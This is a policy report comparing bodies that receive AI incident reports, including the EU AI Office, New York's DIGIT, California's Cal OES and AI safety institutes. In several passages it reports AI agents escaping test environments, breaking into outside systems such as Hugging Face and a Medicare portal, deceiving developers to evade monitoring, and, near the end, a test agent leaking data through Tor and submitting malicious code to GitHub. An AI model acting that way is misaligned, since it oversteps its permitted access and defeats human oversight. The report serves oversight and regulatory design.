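Suppose also that the fault causes 12 incidents in a month, two in each of six industries, and that a regulator looks for a common cause once it has five similar reports. With only two reports each, the six industry regulators would not look for one, but a single office that read all 12 would start after the fifth. In the EU, incidents may be spread across 27 countries as well as industries.

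The EU partly remedies this by requiring national authorities to pass every Article 73 report to the Commission. But the rule that spares companies a second report also keeps many cases from reaching the Commission. Of the three incidents above, the hospital's and the airline's would go only to sectoral regulators, and the lender's would reach the Commission only if it amounted to a large-scale breach of rights.

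Such a pattern can take years to emerge even within one industry. Honda issued its first recall over exploding airbag inflators from the supplier Takata in 2008. US recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators in cars from more than a dozen manufacturers. NHTSA could at least see reports about all of them, and in 2015 it penalised Takata itself. A medical device regulator sees reports only about medical devices, and may have no power over the company that trained the model a device uses.

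EU law gives regulators an indirect route to that company. Under the amended Act, a supplier whose model goes into a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The Future of Life Institute's text also adds fines for breaking this rule. But the model's developer has to help only the provider, so a regulator would have to work through the provider. This rule too is on hold until the high-risk rules apply. The developer's own reports to the AI Office would help only if the developer learned that the incidents involving an allergy, a loan and an aircraft part had something in common.

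### Can regulators hire or borrow the expertise?

Defenders of the sectoral approach reply that regulators have always had to learn new technologies, and can hire or borrow engineers. In 2010, after drivers complained that their Toyotas were accelerating by themselves, NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine the electronic throttle. After ten months, they found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous cases. But in 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after an expert who had studied the source code for longer testified that software defects could have caused it. Borrowed experts can help a regulator answer questions it could not answer alone, but they need time and full access to the code.

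EU countries can call on a pool of independent AI experts, although they may have to pay for the advice. Bommasani and colleagues note that California's governor ordered state agencies in 2023 to evaluate their powers under existing law and recommend updates. That review should at least show the agencies which powers they lack. Hiring AI experts is harder, because dozens of regulators would be competing with AI companies, and with each other, for the same few people. A shared team that any regulator could call on would be cheaper.

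Expertise would help a regulator understand the reports it receives, but an excellent engineer at a banking regulator would still see only the lender's two cases. As a simple remedy, every regulator's form could ask which AI model and version the product uses, and the regulators could pool the answers. The 12 incidents would then appear as 12 entries for the same version of one model. Some companies would struggle to answer. A hospital's supplier may have bought its software from a firm that rents the model from someone else, and a developer can change a model without changing its name.

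## Should one AI agency receive the reports?

A central AI agency is probably the best body to receive reports about general-purpose models. It has a mandate over the companies that train them, it needs only one team of specialists, and it can compare incidents that industry regulators would see separately. The EU already has such an agency, New York will have one from January 2027, and Congress is considering a bill that would create a federal one. But an agency will learn little if the law requires few reports, and so far most reporting thresholds are high.

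### What one agency could see

Developers know little about each other's failures. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, similar incidents, previously undiscovered or undisclosed, came to light at other firms. Presumably the news prompted those firms to look. An agency that received the first report could ask every developer to search its logs without waiting for the incident to make the news.

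How much a single agency helps depends on what developers must report. Suppose six developers each have an AI agent escape a test environment about once every six months, and an investigator needs three cases to recognise a common cause. A developer working alone would have three cases after about 18 months, while an agency that heard of every case would have them after about three months. But if the law covers only cases in which someone gets hurt, and that happens one time in ten, the agency would need about 30 months, longer than a single developer studying its own logs.

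Unlike most industry regulators, one agency can also demand a correction from the model's developer directly.

### The EU's AI Office

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. Models with systemic risk are those so capable that their failures could cause damage across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk.

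The Act does not define undue delay, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, sets deadlines that depend on the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
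| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the developer learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. It must then submit a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

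The Code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches fits the incidents of 2026 best, but Article 73, the Act's rule for high-risk systems, has no such category. OpenAI took four weeks to report the Medicare breach after documenting it. If the victim had been a European portal and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had five days under the Code. This assumes that the Code covered the agent. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and it is less certain how far they apply when a developer uses a model only internally.

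The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. The Code asks for the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and evidence of the model's role. Developers must also explain what they have done and what they recommend the authorities do. Later reports should add the root cause and any related patterns, including data on near misses. The AI Office therefore learns about some near misses, but only those connected to an incident serious enough to report.

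Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still obey Article 55, but it can propose another way of complying, so it can argue for different deadlines. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines, including for refusing access or supplying misleading information. The maximum fine is as high as under Article 73, which for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover.

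These powers partly address GovAI's complaint that EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident. The AI Office can now order something close to such an investigation, for instance after OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face. It is harder to predict whether the Office will do so, partly because it sits in a Commission department that also promotes AI.

### New York's office inside a financial regulator

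New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required developers to submit summaries of their annual safety audits to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, sends incident reports to an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers.

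State officials justified sending reports about escaped agents to a financial regulator by citing its experience with complex, high-risk industries, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI?* (2025). The department has also been prominent in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Banks and insurers already have to notify it of cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so it has experience running a reporting scheme with a short deadline.

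The Act gives frontier developers the same 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The report can be brief, but it must include the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. As in California, the developer has to work out which authority is appropriate.

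Members of the public may also report, but the office is only required to review reports from developers. The office may refer reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state attorney general. The state's public records law does not apply to the reports. From 2028 the office will send the governor and legislative leaders an anonymised summary each year.

The Act's penalties are modest. The attorney general, not the office, can sue a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the Act sets no penalty if they don't. The office can fine companies $1,000 a day for failing to file a registration statement or correct a false one. The Act does not expressly empower the office to inspect a developer or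 take a model off the market.

The Act's reporting threshold is high. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other incidents count only if they involve catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it in New York unless the agent had also deceived the company in this way.

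The office may therefore receive very few incident reports. Large developers must also send it a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default, and these summaries may reveal more than the incident reports. The office can also write rules that add reporting requirements, including for information that emerges after a critical safety incident.

The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), has spent its first months on basic administration. It gained its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Hochul also said that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", but that might need a firmer legal basis because the Act's clause on new requirements concerns reporting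 and publication.

The local radio station WRFA reported in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) that a registration scheme would start in November. DIGIT has since opened registration, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general, Letitia James, announced her own AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

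### Illinois and the states' common approach

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires developers to report significant safety incidents, and it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

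In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sees transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of the three state laws. He thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against prescribing how developers should build models, but it applies less well to incident reports, which are confidential in New York. The public cannot use confidential reports to hold developers to their promises, so the reports' usefulness depends on what the receiving body does with them. The AI Office can follow a report with an evaluation or a recall, while New York relies mostly on publicity, referrals and lawsuits.

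### Which receiver would Congress choose?

The main bills in Congress would send incident reports to the Department of Commerce. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to receive them. Developers would have 72 hours to report, or 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if lives were at imminent risk. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports.

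The bill copies much of its language from the state laws but drops the injury requirement. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights. They would probably have had to report the Medicare breach, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

After a critical safety incident, the under secretary could also act on the report by requiring the largest developers to undergo an extra assessment by a licensed independent organisation. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

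The table compares the three receivers. The last row is based on a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $40 billion that reports an incident four weeks late.

| | EU AI Office | New York's DIGIT | Under secretary in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Bill in Congress |
| First report due | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours | 72 hours |
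| Loss of control that injures nobody | Reportable if it causes other serious harm, such as a cyber breach | Reportable only with dangerous deception or catastrophic damage | Reportable |
| Power over the model | Evaluation, restriction, recall | None expressly in the Act | Extra assessments; the secretary can suspend a model |
| Maximum fine | $1.2 billion | $1 million for a first violation | $28 million |

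The AI Incident Reporting Act, from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, is narrower. Companies would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents, and the department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the gravest, according to PYMNTS, which cites Reuters. The incidents include attempts by a model to evade human oversight. Moran's office says companies could file an initial report and supplement it later, and the department could share reports with intelligence agencies and law enforcement.

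A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy, rather than the Department of Commerce, evaluate advanced AI. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and national security research experience, but the bill contains no standing system for incident reports, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

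Each of these bills is far from certain to pass. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce, with sponsors from both parties. Moran's bill went to the same committee in June with one Republican sponsor, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, although members can reintroduce them.

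### Slow to build

A new agency takes time to become useful. The AI Office started work in 2024 and could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. New York's office hired its first full-time employee about nine months after Hochul signed the original Act. The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary 180 days to set up a reporting channel, so even if the Act passed in December 2026, the channel might not open until June 2027.

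New York has reduced this problem by placing its office inside an established department, which can lend it lawyers and secure systems. It also charges large developers for the office's costs, so the budget need not depend on each year's taxes. Delay also does less damage if sectoral regulators keep receiving the reports they already get. Hiring people who can question a frontier developer's engineers is harder, and an office with one full-time employee cannot yet do much of that questioning.

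### Too little sector knowledge

A central AI agency will not know how many tumours a good mammography tool misses, but it doesn't need to if the device regulator judges the harm to patients while the AI agency checks whether the same model is failing elsewhere. This requires each agency to refer reports to the other. New York's Act lets the office share reports with other state regulators but does not require them to share theirs.

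The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the Act significantly expands the Department of Financial Services' authority, but banking supervision does little to prepare an examiner for a model that helps someone make a pathogen. The department's connections to other financial regulators may help, though. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), published in *Lawfare*, proposes that the state share confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

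### Easy to bypass

Companies and lawmakers can also bypass a central agency. A developer might prefer to report to a federal body that cannot fine it. California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet some state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). New York sensibly requires a developer that uses this option for incident reports to send the state office a copy at the same time. Any legislature that allows more than one receiver could require the same, since sending a copy takes almost no effort.

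Federal law could remove the state receivers. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace. Under the bill, New York's attorney general could still opt in to the federal reports, but DIGIT's specialists would have no right to them.

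The same post criticises the bill for omitting whistleblower protection. Employees could report an incident to the under secretary in confidence, but the bill would not stop an employer who found out from firing them. This is a serious weakness because the scheme otherwise depends on developers to report their own incidents. Congress could fix it by restoring the protections from the Great American AI Act, the broader draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of.

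A central agency will miss some incidents because no frontier developer knows about them, including many that involve models running on users' own computers. Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on computing power, such as New York's 10²⁶ operations, cannot capture the risk of AI agents, which depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. They would extend reporting to the other companies in the supply chain and make it easier to report. New York's office can already take reports from the public, so it could start by making its form easy to find and use.

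## Why did California choose its emergency services office, and how has it worked?

When California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025, it assigned AI incident reports to its emergency services office, Cal OES, instead of creating an AI agency. Most Californians know Cal OES for its work on earthquakes and wildfires. Legislative staff explained why the state needed the reports but seem not to have explained why Cal OES should receive them. The office has some of what a receiving body needs, including staff on duty at all hours and close links to the police and the FBI. Almost a year after the law took effect, there is little evidence of how well Cal OES handles AI reports, probably because the law requires so few of them.

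### What Cal OES does

Cal OES coordinates the state's response to disasters. When a fire is too large for one county's crews, Cal OES brings in help from elsewhere and asks the federal government for money. Its warning centre takes calls day and night. Companies that spill hazardous chemicals already have to phone the centre, which then alerts the agencies that can respond. Cal OES therefore has long experience of taking mandatory reports from companies and passing them on, which is most of what SB 53 requires it to do.

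The office also runs the state's 9-1-1 system and carries out its homeland security strategy. For 2026–27 the governor proposed a budget of $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Most of the money, $2.4 billion, is for grants and disaster funding.

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of the office, receives the AI reports. Its job under state law is to make cyber incidents rarer and less damaging. Its members include the attorney general's office, the highway patrol, the state universities, the FBI and the Secret Service, and it has its own response team. The centre hosts the reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which links to a secure portal for developers and the public.

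If an AI agent broke into one hospital's network, a report to this centre would reach people who could warn other hospitals within hours. The centre could help less if a model had been deceiving its own developer, because no computer network would be under attack.

### How the choice came about

California first considered other bodies to receive the reports. An early version of SB 1047, a more demanding 2024 bill, would have sent them to a new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, according to the California Legislature's summary. The version that reached Governor Gavin Newsom would have created a Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated the largest models without regard to how people used them. He then commissioned the report by Bommasani, Singer and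 colleagues, which recommended mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users.

The same senator, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 in 2025. Under its July version, developers would have reported to the attorney general. The state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to receive the reports and enforce the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025). By 5 September, lawmakers had changed the bill to send the reports to Cal OES instead.

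The recorded reasons for choosing the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) are general. In an analysis for the California State Assembly's privacy committee, staff wrote that the reporting system should help the state deal with potential harms before they became catastrophes, and should foster cooperation between government and companies. The attorney general or a new board could have served both aims about as well. When staff did compare Cal OES with another body, they preferred to send urgent cases to law enforcement, which would be able to respond "swiftly and effectively in ways OES may not be".

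The rest is inference. Lawmakers moved the reports while they were softening the bill in other ways, such as dropping a requirement for independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removing the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered. Replacing a prosecutor with a disaster office fits this pattern, and it may have made the bill easier for companies to accept. It could also make their reports more candid. The switch seems to have been hurried, because the California Legislature's (2025) analysis for the Assembly's final vote twice calls the new receiver the "Office of Emergency Management" instead of the Office of Emergency Services.

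Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, saying it balanced public protection with the industry's growth (Governor of California, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What developers must report

The duty applies to every frontier developer. SB 53, like New York's later law, defines these as developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The cases in the right-hand column are invented, and each falls just short of being a critical safety incident.

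| Critical safety incident | Case that developers need not report |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | A foreign spy agency copies the weights but has not yet hurt anyone with them |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An unsupervised agent steals $300 million |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | An escaped agent shuts down a retailer's servers for a week |
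| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | A model does the same in a test designed to provoke deception |

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime. The agent's theft of $300 million would fall well short of the $1 billion threshold.

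The first and third kinds were broader until September 2025, when lawmakers limited them to incidents that actually cause injury. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell below the threshold because it physically hurt nobody, but it might have been reportable under an earlier draft.

### Fifteen days, or twenty-four hours

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the same basic details that New York requires. Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that companies may not know all the facts within 15 days. The law partly addresses this by letting a developer amend its report when it learns more.

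If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police, a public safety agency or another appropriate authority. The Assembly's staff gave the example of a developer that finds its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon. The developer would alert law enforcement first, then report to Cal OES within the usual 15 days. So although California chose an emergency office, the urgent reports may go to another agency. A developer could perhaps choose Cal OES as its public safety agency, but the law does not require it to.

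The 24-hour rule also has a gap, because it applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk, and most kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already occurred. If a developer discovers that an escaped agent is inside a hospital's network and may soon disable its ventilators, the law, read literally, does not require a warning until the agent has injured someone, unless it has also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. Even the bioweapon in the staff's example might not count until somebody used it. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, but the rule is also meant to bind companies that would not.

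### What happens to a report

As in New York, members of the public can also report incidents, but the office only has to review reports from developers. This keeps it from having to work through hundreds of minor complaints about chatbots. However, a report from a hospital or small business that noticed a real incident before the developer did could go unreviewed.

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets in writing. The industry groups thought this was too frequent and warned that the summaries could attract criminals and foreign spies. This worry is reasonable, because a collection of several companies' accounts of their own weak points would be more useful to a spy than any single account. The law requires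 Cal OES to limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

California's public records law does not cover the incident reports or the summaries. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reporting law does not mention sharing them with other states, foreign governments, the victims of an incident or rival developers. If Cal OES learned of a breach like the one at Medicare, it could tell the federal government, but the law has no procedure for telling the Australian government.

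From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the governor and legislature an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters, a nonprofit news site, pointed out that the public will not learn which models were involved.

Cal OES's only significant rule-making power here is to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to California's reporting rules, if it is at least about as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the federal version then counts as complying with California's, but if it breaks the federal rules, it also breaks California law.

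This could make voluntary federal guidance binding, but only on companies that opt in. The October 2026 guidance on control incidents covers much more than SB 53 does, and it is unclear whether it would qualify. Even if it did, companies would have little reason to choose the stricter option. The federal rule also need not require reports to California, so Cal OES could approve an equivalent and then stop receiving reports from the companies that use it, whereas New York will still get copies.

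### One office receives, another enforces

California has split the work of overseeing frontier developers among four bodies.

| Task | Body |
|---|---|
| Receive incident reports and internal-use summaries | Cal OES |
| Sue developers that break the law, and publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports | Attorney general |
| Recommend which developers and models the law should cover, from 2027 | Department of Technology |
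| Certify independent organisations to test AI models, by 1 January 2028 | Government Operations Agency |

The last task comes from SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report, but only from large developers. As in New York, smaller frontier developers must report but face no penalty if they don't.

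One drawback of California's arrangement is that Cal OES, which reads the reports, cannot punish a company for a bad one. The attorney general can, but has to learn of the problem first, and the law permits Cal OES to pass reports on without requiring it to. If a company never files a report, both offices would probably hear of the incident only from a whistleblower, a victim or the news.

### Does Cal OES have the staff?

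The governor's budget proposal suggests that the state expected a small job. It included two positions, about one in every thousand at Cal OES, and $618,000 a year to run the SB 53 scheme. It also included three positions and $668,000 for Cal OES to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. Before the law passed, the Assembly's appropriations staff had thought that Cal OES's work might cost in the low millions of dollars a year. The new money was for the fiscal year starting in July 2026, six months after developers had to begin reporting.

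The same proposal gave the Department of Justice eight positions and $2.2 million for SB 53. The department had wanted the same number of staff in August 2025, when it was also going to receive the reports. The state therefore planned to have four times as many people enforcing the law as running the office that reads the reports.

Investigating an incident properly can be expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the access free. At full price, model access for one such investigation would use about two-thirds of Cal OES's yearly SB 53 money, not counting salaries.

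Cal OES has since found at least one person whose background closely fits the reports that SB 53 is meant to produce. Its AI science adviser, Michael Chen, used to work at METR, where he helped review a developer's assessment of the risk of sabotage by AI agents and contributed to a catalogue of incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. According to *Michael Chen*, a profile on the site of the AI safety research programme MATS, he advises the office's leaders on critical safety incidents and on risks from developers' internal use of AI.

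However, Chen is not an employee of Cal OES. The adviser is formally employed by the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit, according to its job advertisement, *AI Science Advisor to California Governor's Office of Emergency Services*. This probably makes specialists easier to hire, but Cal OES could lose its expertise if the arrangement ended. The council also planned to advertise more junior posts, but even with these, Cal OES would have a small team of advisers rather than a unit of investigators.

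Disasters could also take staff away from AI work. If a serious AI incident happened during a bad week of wildfires, the office's leaders would be busy with the fires. In Cal OES's *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025), completed nine days before SB 53 took effect, managers listed a single risk, the loss of experienced staff, and did not mention AI. Nearly 38% of the workforce was 50 or older, and managers warned that disaster activations could strain staffing further.

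No public count exists of the reports Cal OES has received. The state's list of mandatory reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first summary and shows nothing filed yet. That summary may not tell outsiders much. If Cal OES has reviewed only one or two incidents, it cannot describe them in useful detail without revealing which company was involved. If it has reviewed none, readers will not know whether California had a safe year or every incident fell below the threshold.

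Lawmakers have reason to ask Cal OES for more than the minimum reporting. Its project to modernise the 9-1-1 system was supposed to take until 2022 and cost $132 million over five years. By March 2026 the state had spent $456.6 million, and Cal OES was aiming to finish in 2030. Building a web form for AI companies is much easier than modernising some 450 dispatch centres, but the office's reporting on the project is more relevant. According to the Senate committee's staff, its earlier updates "did not mention or understated significant challenges". Because the AI reports are secret, the legislature will depend on Cal OES to tell it how the scheme is going.

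### Is it the wrong office?

When Newsom signed the law, McKay asked in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* whether Cal OES would know what to do with a report of "dangerous deceptive behavior" by a model. It is a good question because emergency managers specialize in dealing with consequences. They know how many ambulances a collapsed bridge needs, and can send them without knowing why the bridge fell. When a model evades its developer's monitoring, there may be no consequences yet, and the work is to understand why it happened.

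SB 53 also gives Cal OES no express power to demand logs, inspect a laboratory or order a developer to change a model. If an AI company omitted something as important as the pedestrian dragging that Cruise left out of its crash report, Cal OES could ask for more information but would have little legal power to require it.

Defenders of the choice can fairly argue that no existing office was clearly better. California had no body with both AI engineers and power over developers. The attorney general's consumer lawyers could sue, but they too would have had to hire specialists. A new board would have taken time to build, as New York's experience shows. During an attack, the cybersecurity centre's links to the FBI and the utilities are more useful than anything a new AI office could build in its first year.

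The choice is harder to defend on grounds of trust. California did not promise AI companies the kind of protection that pilots get when they report to NASA, and Cal OES may pass the companies' reports to other state agencies. A company's lawyers will probably assume that the attorney general may one day read whatever they send. California therefore gets only part of the candour that a body without regulatory powers, such as Cal OES, can attract.

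Bommasani told CalMatters that the law's practical effect would depend heavily on how the state implemented and enforced it, and on the resources of the agencies in charge. So far the reporting threshold has mattered more, because better engineers at Cal OES would have made no difference to incidents that nobody had to report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats how to triage reports as an early decision that will shape the state's approach for years. Chen, a co-author, worked on the report before he moved to Cal OES.

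### The November 2026 recommendations

The incidents of 2026 led Newsom to reconsider the law. On 18 September he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts. The agency was to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like those recently reported. It was also to consider whether independent verifiers should work inside the large developers' laboratories and check their safety documents, and whether frontier models should have a "kill switch". Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the kill switch proposal revived part of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

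The governor's office published the results on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency recommends that the state expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. Developers would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

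If California's law had covered incidents like the Medicare breach and the 15 days had started when OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, documented it, the company's report would have been due at Cal OES by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. Cal OES would still have had to think to notify Australia.

Widening the definition would also mean much more work. The governor's office counts dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Suppose Cal OES received 50 such reports a year and each took one person two weeks to understand and follow up. That would be 100 weeks of work, more than two people can do in a year after holidays, with no time left for the quarterly summaries. If lawmakers widen the definition without raising the budget, Cal OES will probably file reports without reading them properly.

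No one has publicly settled who would hold the new powers. The governor's office announcement gives the shutdown authority to "the state" without naming an agency. The Government Operations Agency seems the natural choice for the standards and testing, because it already has to certify the independent verifiers and it led the work on the recommendations. But a shutdown order might have to go out at three in the morning, when Cal OES has people on duty. Whoever signed it would need to know whether switching off the model would stop the harm, which it might not if the agent had already copied itself to someone else's servers. They would also have to weigh the benefit of a shutdown against cutting off every hospital and business that relies on the model.

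Cal OES could run the emergency line while an on-call technical team advised a senior official with the legal power to give the order. The state would need to write this arrangement into law and rehearse it, as it does for earthquakes. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will make the decision.

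## Can an AI safety institute receive incident reports?

The staff of an AI safety institute would probably understand an incident report better than anyone else in government. But the institutes in the UK and the US cannot make a company report an incident, hand over its logs or withdraw a model. A report sent to either of them leads to action only if the company cooperates or someone with more authority steps in.

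### What the institutes are

The UK opened the first AI safety institute in November 2023. Its job was to gather evidence on the risks of advanced AI, because governments cannot regulate well what they don't understand (UK government, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*). In early 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and widened its work to include AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to the OECD's profile of the institute. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

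The American institute has changed its name twice. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards institute NIST. According to NIST, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI's official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

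Ministers set up the British institute and Lutnick reorganised the American one, CAISI, both without legislation. In 2025 the British institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 budget.

Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements, under which a developer lets the institute test a model, often before release, and the institute shares its findings with the developer. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page include testing, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements, but not receiving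 incident reports.

### An incident inside the British institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a serious incident of its own in July 2026, which it described in its *Incident Report* (2026). To measure how well AI agents could hack, its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

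On the morning of 28 July, the security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

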